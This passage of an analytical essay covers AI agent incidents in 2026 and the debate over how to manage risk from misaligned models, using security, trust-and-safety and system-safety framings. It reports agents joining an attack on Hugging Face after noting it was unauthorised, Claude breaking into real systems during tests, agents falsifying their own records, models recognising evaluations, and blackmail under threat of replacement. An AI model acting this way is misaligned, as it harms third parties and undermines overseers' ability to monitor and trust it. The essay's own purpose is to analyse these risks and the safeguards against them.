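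OpenAI's publications also explain the agents' reasoning in more detail than the staff's. The August post quotes several agents and describes one as having forgotten "its initial qualms". *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the technical report contains essentially no reasoning from employees. The critics' best evidence is that readers can see what an agent wrote before it joined the attack, but not why the people on call in June thought the test could continue. A heading in the technical report even still describes tests like ExploitGym as taking place in "a secure environment".

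The criticism is less convincing as a rejection of the alignment reading. Agents wrote that an action was unauthorised and then took it, which we can observe without deciding whether a model has intentions. Missing safeguards explain why the agents succeeded, but not why they tried. Calling a model misaligned also doesn't excuse its maker. OpenAI chose the rewards and tasks, disabled the safeguards and restarted the tests, so it is responsible for the model's tendencies as well as for the sandbox.

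Khlaaf's charge that OpenAI is absolving itself also fits the August post less well, in which OpenAI admits weaknesses in training, monitoring and incident response, and says the incident "should never have occurred". Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) combines the readings better. It calls the event a major security failure that OpenAI turned into a publicity opportunity, and warns that modern models in general can fulfil a request in ways nobody wanted.

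### Safeguards that stopped the defenders

Hugging Face ran into a different failure when it investigated the attack. It wanted AI models to help reconstruct what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 actions. It first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours what it thought would normally take days.

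The company didn't name the providers or say how many requests they blocked, and it stressed that it wasn't arguing against safeguards. Still, the incident is a concrete example of Moussouris's complaint about Fable 5, because the agents were running with reduced safeguards while their victim faced the full set.

Wijk and colleagues had the same trouble at OpenAI, where classifiers at first interfered with their analysis of the transcripts. OpenAI gave them access to GPT-5.6 Sol without those classifiers. The victim of an attack can't usually get such access within hours, although OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users.

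### The remedies

By late August OpenAI had adopted something from each reading:

| Reading | What it calls for | What OpenAI did or began |
|---|---|---|
| Poor containment | Sealed tests and live monitoring | Stricter isolation, and compulsory monitoring of written reasoning when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests |
| A misaligned model | Different training, and evidence that it worked | Rewards for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, and training to distrust unauthorised instructions |
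| The company's responsibility | Accountable decisions that outsiders can check | Clearer rules on who must respond and who can stop or restart a test, and a limited outside investigation |

It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. When it published its reports, its largest planned training run was still on hold while it ran smaller tests.

The monitoring is probably the most useful immediate change, but the estimate that it would have given more than a day's warning should be treated with some caution, because OpenAI tested the system on an incident it already understood. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and staff had received one on 27 June and let the test continue. A less prominent rule may therefore matter more. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes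 that the alert is false.

Rewarding agents for stopping directly addresses the problem of impossible tasks. OpenAI will have to check that agents also stop in situations unlike the training tasks, because earlier attempts to train out bad behaviour have often worked only in the situations developers checked. The *straight laced postmortem* doubts that the company has understood the difficulty, and says OpenAI treats the problem as "mostly prosaic" when it isn't. The remedies are indeed mostly ordinary engineering, but many of the failures were ordinary too.

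OpenAI did the least about responsibility. Its new rules on stopping a test are internal, so it can change them, and outsiders can't tell whether staff follow them. Khlaaf also wanted AI companies to put more resources into abilities that mainly help defenders, such as detecting attacks and writing secure code, and to put less emphasis on building exploits. OpenAI says it uses its models to strengthen its own defences, but it resumed some of its research without announcing such a shift.

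### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI set the dates that Wijk and colleagues could examine and agreed on seven questions with them, including one it had asked them to add. The agreement did not cover how well the safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether OpenAI's response and remedies were adequate. These subjects would do most to test the containment, alignment and responsibility readings, and the public depends mainly on OpenAI's own account of all of them. The Decoder reported that METR had called for root-cause investigations, and the agreement fell well short of that.

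The investigators couldn't run the research model that led the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. OpenAI also selected the roughly 1,300 transcripts that the investigators read, though a check of 100 randomly chosen messages suggested that the agents in those transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the message board's activity. Some agents had falsified parts of their own records. The investigators found only small, obvious tests of this but couldn't rule out subtler cases.

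OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public. It limited the report to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning and removed some details of how it had trained the research model. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They said they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this had influenced some of their judgements about drafting and redactions, but they stood by their conclusions.

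Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the team had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the material, even though agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One of its summaries didn't make clear that an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a misleading description. The team never caught GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

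## Which view fits the risk from misaligned models, and where each misleads

Misaligned-model risk is the risk that a model acts harmfully against its developers' intentions, with no human directing it. Alignment researchers study this risk, but many of the methods companies use to manage it come from professions that deal with people, such as security (intruders) and trust and safety (abusive users). The table gives each profession's usual answers to four questions about a failure, and the reason those answers are less reliable for a misaligned model.

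| Question | Security's usual answer | Trust and safety's usual answer | What a misaligned model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the threat actor? | Someone who breaks in | A user who breaks the rules | The company's own product may do the harm, with access the company gave it |
| How bad is it? | As bad as the worst an attacker could do | Severity multiplied by frequency | The frequency may depend on the stakes |
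| What is a fix? | A patch for a fault that someone has located | A lower rate | Nobody can point to the fault, and the model may recognise the test |
| Who should be told? | The maker first, then everyone | The public, in totals | The maker often knows first, and outsiders may never find out |

### Who the threat actor is

Suppose the company in *Cheating agent* wants to let the agent run its payroll. A security engineer would ask how much money someone could steal with the agent's password, and would try to reduce that amount before giving the agent the password. This is the right place to start, because the answer doesn't depend on whether the agent is dishonest, careless or following instructions a stranger hid in text it reads.

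The security view misleads when something goes wrong and nobody can find an outside attacker, because people are then tempted to blame the setup. Anthropic did this after Claude broke into real systems during tests that should have had no internet access. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's complaint that the company told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later backed away from the letter, and Dario Amodei agreed that the company could have handled it better. The misconfiguration explains how Claude could reach those systems, but the company had to study the transcripts to find out whether Claude had noticed that they were real.

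Trust and safety staff can count something as a failure even if nobody broke in. They are also used to comparing many conversations, which helps them spot an agent whose actions each look reasonable on their own. But their penalties apply to users, so if a developer bans the customer whose agent cheated, the next customer gets the same agent.

### How bad it is

Security researchers judge a weakness by the worst that could happen, so they are unlikely to dismiss a catastrophic failure because it is rare. But the worst case depends mostly on what the agent can access. An honest agent and a dishonest one with the same password have the same worst case, so knowing the worst case gives a company a reason to limit what the password gives access to but doesn't help it choose between the agents.

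A trust and safety team would estimate how often each agent misbehaves. A low rate is reassuring if the bad actions are independent of one another and of the stakes, and if the agent behaves the same way whether or not it thinks anyone is watching. But a misaligned model might violate any of these conditions.

Suppose a company's agents take 100 million actions a year, and one in a million is bad. One action in 100,000 is high-stakes, such as approving a very large payment. A bad action costs $10 million if it is high-stakes and $100 otherwise.

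| | Bad actions spread at random | All bad actions in high-stakes moments |
|---|---|---|
| Bad actions a year | 100 | 100 |
| High-stakes moments a year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of high-stakes moments that go wrong | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 |
| Expected cost a year | About $20,000 | $1 billion |

A reviewer who read a million random actions would expect to find one bad action in either case, and see only about ten high-stakes moments. Reading 100 high-stakes moments would be much more informative. If a tenth of them go wrong, the chance of finding no bad action among 100 is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Trust and safety teams already sample suspicious conversations at a higher rate, so they know how to do this. But they would have to decide beforehand which moments are high-stakes, and the result would still mislead them if the agent could tell which moments they would check.

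Anthropic's search for more break-ins suggests how uneven real rates can be. It scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the four incidents it already knew about but nothing else as serious, a rate of about one in 120 million. But all four occurred in evaluations that one partner had built. Anthropic had first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and these contained three of the incidents, or one in 47,000. In the British institute's hacking exercise, the rate was about one in five, based on the nine runs out of 43 that Anthropic counted.

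All the incidents happened in hacking tests with the usual safeguards off, so these figures don't predict how a customer's agent would behave. But someone who knew only the lowest figure would badly underestimate the danger of running another hacking test with an internet connection.

### What would count as a fix

Security engineers repeat the attack after a repair, and they prefer limits that hold however the model behaves. Both habits are useful here, but engineers would be wrong to consider the problem solved once the repair works. If evaluators correct the misconfiguration behind the four break-ins, Claude can't reach the internet from that test, but any tendency to continue an attack remains. That tendency may also be stronger or weaker in a newly trained model, whereas patched code usually stays patched in the next version of a program.

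Trust and safety teams expect to keep measuring after a fix because abusers change their methods. Developers need to do the same because they keep changing their models. They may mistake a lower count of failures for better behaviour, but the count also falls when monitoring stops working. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security readers, says that in August Anthropic disclosed a gap in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers that it had overlooked for eleven months. Any count that relied on the missing classifiers would have been too low during that period. Training studies have also found that a model can score better on a test partly because it recognises the test.

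A fix for a misaligned model usually lowers the estimated chance that the model will misbehave and limits the damage if that estimate is wrong. The company has to redo the estimate whenever it retrains the model or gives it more access.

### Who should be told

The security community's reason for an embargo is weaker for many misaligned tendencies. A criminal gains little from learning that an agent cheats on programming tasks, but a customer who is about to let it run payroll needs to know immediately. If the developer's own staff found the problem in an unreleased model, there may also be no outsider who can threaten to publish it.

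Trust and safety teams publish totals regularly, so readers can follow them over time. But a total can hide the single transcript that should worry people most, and it doesn't show whether the failures were spread out or concentrated.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), one of METR's investigators of the July breach, wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the underlying evidence. Cotra argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies' claims about this are too vague to verify or disprove. Rival developers mostly learn about one another's safety work from public documents, which rarely contain enough detail for them to repeat it. Publishing more would also bring in scientists who don't profit from faster development and let readers judge the quality of the investigators'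 work.

The main objection is that some evidence about risk is also valuable to competitors. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. The redactions protect Anthropic's business, but speeding up competitors is also a safety concern if faster progress makes AI more dangerous. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers knew where they had to trust METR's judgement.

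Redaction doesn't always remove this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Apart from the exceptions METR noted, the four companies had redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions.

### The model as an insider

In October 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026) that companies should treat advanced models as insider risks, as they already treat employees who could do damage with their legitimate access. This approach keeps security's practices without assuming an outside attacker. Nadella reasoned that any capable actor with access to important systems "can make mistakes or be compromised", and he didn't think models were necessarily malicious.

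Nadella wanted companies to check models' identities, limit their access and keep records of what they do, as they do with employees. He thought that no model should be the only judge of its own work, and that the controls on what a model can do should sit outside it. Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, notes that Nadella also wanted companies to tell the people affected quickly when a system fails, and that he didn't accept a model provider's assurances as a substitute for the customer's own controls.

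This answers the question of who the threat actor is better than either profession usually does. A company can prepare for harm from inside without first deciding whether a mistake, a stranger's text or the model's own tendencies would cause it. Nadella says he is setting aside "the hard problem of alignment". His advice is sensible, though it also suits Microsoft, which sells both AI and software for managing access.

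The most important difference between a model and an employee, though, is that a company may run thousands of copies of the model. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being a thief. It should expect one thief, whom the other 999 may notice. Now suppose the firm runs 1,000 copies of one agent, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the underlying model is inclined to steal. The expected number of thieves is still one, but there is a 99.9% chance that the firm has none and a 0.1% chance that it has 1,000, with no honest colleagues to report them.

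In practice, copies of a model don't always act alike. Some agents refused to join the July attack on Hugging Face, for example. But copies still have far more in common than 1,000 employees do. Nadella recommends using several different models for important work. That should help, but models from different companies learn from much of the same text and may share faults.

Employers also rely on deterrence. A dishonest employee can lose his salary, reputation and freedom, while a model has none of these. In Anthropic's blackmail simulation, the threat of replacement made several models behave worse. Employers can also learn from an employee's past, because few people can keep up an act for 20 years. A new model has only a few months of test results, some of which may reflect its ability to recognise a test.

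In other respects, a model is easier to assess than a job applicant. A developer can put a model through the same temptation 10,000 times with small changes and read a record of everything it did in its last deployment, which an employer can't do with an applicant. The developer therefore has less excuse for relying on general impressions of the model's character.

### Safety engineering without an attacker

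Nadella still starts with an actor who might go wrong, while system-safety engineers start with the accident they want to prevent. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that accidents can happen even when every part works as specified, because nothing keeps the parts within safe limits when they interact. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its software mistook a jolt from the unfolding legs for a landing and shut off the engines, even though no part had broken and no one had attacked it.

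Leveson's method begins with a list of losses. The analyst then asks how each command in the system could lead to one of them. A command can be missing or wrong, come at the wrong time, last too long, or stop too soon. For the payroll agent, the analyst would consider a payment that never goes out, a payment to the wrong account, a payment before anyone has approved it, and a payroll run that stops halfway.

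The analyst looks for causes only after that. A misread instruction, a reward for speed, hidden text in an invoice, and a tendency to cheat all go on the same list. The company can plan for each of them without deciding whether it belongs to security, trust and safety, or alignment. It also doesn't have to prove what the agent "wanted", which makes this approach particularly useful after an incident.

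In 1993 Leveson and Clark Turner published an investigation of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients between 1985 and 1987. After one of the early overdoses, the manufacturer couldn't reproduce the fault. It suspected a switch, changed the design and claimed that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. The overdoses continued because the software had errors. An older machine had one of the same errors, but nobody had noticed because independent hardware blocked the overdoses. A developer that retrains a model after one bad incident could make the same mistake if it fixes the first cause it suspects and takes the next few months without an incident as proof that the fix worked.

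Heidy Khlaaf, the critic of OpenAI's sandboxes, brought this tradition to AI in a 2023 paper on assurance, which means showing that a system is safe enough for its job. She argued that engineers can't assess hazards properly until they have defined the conditions in which the system will operate, as makers of self-driving cars do when they specify roads, speeds and weather. She also objected to equating alignment with safety, because a system can do exactly what its designers intended and still hurt people.

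This approach assumes that engineers know what the system is for and how its parts connect, and can identify most of the hazards in advance. Those assumptions are reasonable for a radiation machine. For a general-purpose agent, it is still fairly easy to list the possible losses, but not the ways they could happen. A diagram of OpenAI's hacking test would have shown the agents working separately, as planned, and would have left out the message board they improvised. Failure rates are also harder to estimate for a model than for a switch, because a model may behave better when it is being tested.

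Khlaaf could reply that a company shouldn't use an agent for critical work if it can't describe the conditions the agent will face. That argument is strong for a power station, and probably for payroll. But AI developers already use agents in much of their own research, so someone has to estimate the risk this poses now.

### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

Anthropic has been publishing such estimates since October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) raised the rating for misalignment to "low". It covered the company's models as of 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable model that Anthropic used only internally.

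The August report defines misalignment very broadly, as any computation inside a model that could influence its output and that a reasonable person with full understanding would find unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's written principles for Claude (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*). The computation counts even if nobody can observe it. Security researchers want a failure that someone can reproduce, and trust and safety teams want one they can count, but it might be impossible to do either with a computation that nobody can observe.

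Anthropic divides the main part of the risk into three kinds of misalignment. Some is already known. The rest is unknown, and could be either pervasive, meaning that it appears across a broad range of inputs, or context-dependent, meaning that it appears only in narrow conditions that tests might miss. For each kind, the risk is

P × H × U,

where P is the probability that it exists, H is the expected catastrophic harm if it does, and U is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Known misalignment certainly exists, so Anthropic argues that H is low. It considers unknown pervasive misalignment very unlikely, because training, tests and experience with earlier models would probably have exposed it.

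Anthropic is less confident about context-dependent misalignment. Mowshowitz objects that this kind may be at least as dangerous, because the trigger could be that the model has a lot to gain. The bad actions would then happen when the stakes are high, as in the billion-dollar column of the payroll company's table.

Part of the argument for a low U is that a model would need many attempts to cause a catastrophe, and Anthropic would probably notice at least one. If monitoring had an independent 10% chance of catching each attempt, it would have a 99.5% chance of catching at least one of 50 (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). But if monitoring misses them all for the same reason, such as nobody reviewing that type of work, 50 attempts may be hardly easier to catch than one. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic didn't notice the internet access in its own hacking tests until OpenAI's breach prompted a review. Anthropic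 found the fourth break-in in August, though it had happened in January.

When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment section for METR in October, they accepted the "low" rating, but for a different main reason, the models' limited capabilities. They put much less weight on safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

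A clean result from an unreliable test is much weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and that a safe model always passes the tests. If the tests catch 90% of dangerous models, a pass reduces the chance to about 1%. If they catch only 20%, a pass reduces it only to about 8%. Nobody knows the detection rate for Anthropic's tests, and a test that catches deliberately misaligned practice models may not do as well on a model that became misaligned in some other way.

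METR (2026) had raised similar doubts in March. It agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but worried that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened the alignment assessment, which had also missed some minor misbehaviour. It also said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is the trust and safety kind of evidence, and it is useful for assessing common failures. It is reassuring about rare, high-stakes failures only if those weeks included enough high-stakes situations.

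Anthropic acknowledged many of the same problems. Its listed limitations include that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. So the two sides mostly agree about what could be wrong with the evidence, but disagree about how much confidence it still justifies.

METR's agreement is also a limited check, since Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight". But Anthropic redacted none of the review, and METR has rejected the company's reasoning before. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report hadn't adequately supported a "very low" rating for the risk from models that automate AI research.

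The difference in reasons matters because a model's limited abilities are a temporary safeguard. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. By then Anthropic had released a newer model, Claude Opus 5. If models speed up the work of building their successors, Anthropic will have less time to find better evidence about alignment before it can no longer rely on their limited abilities.
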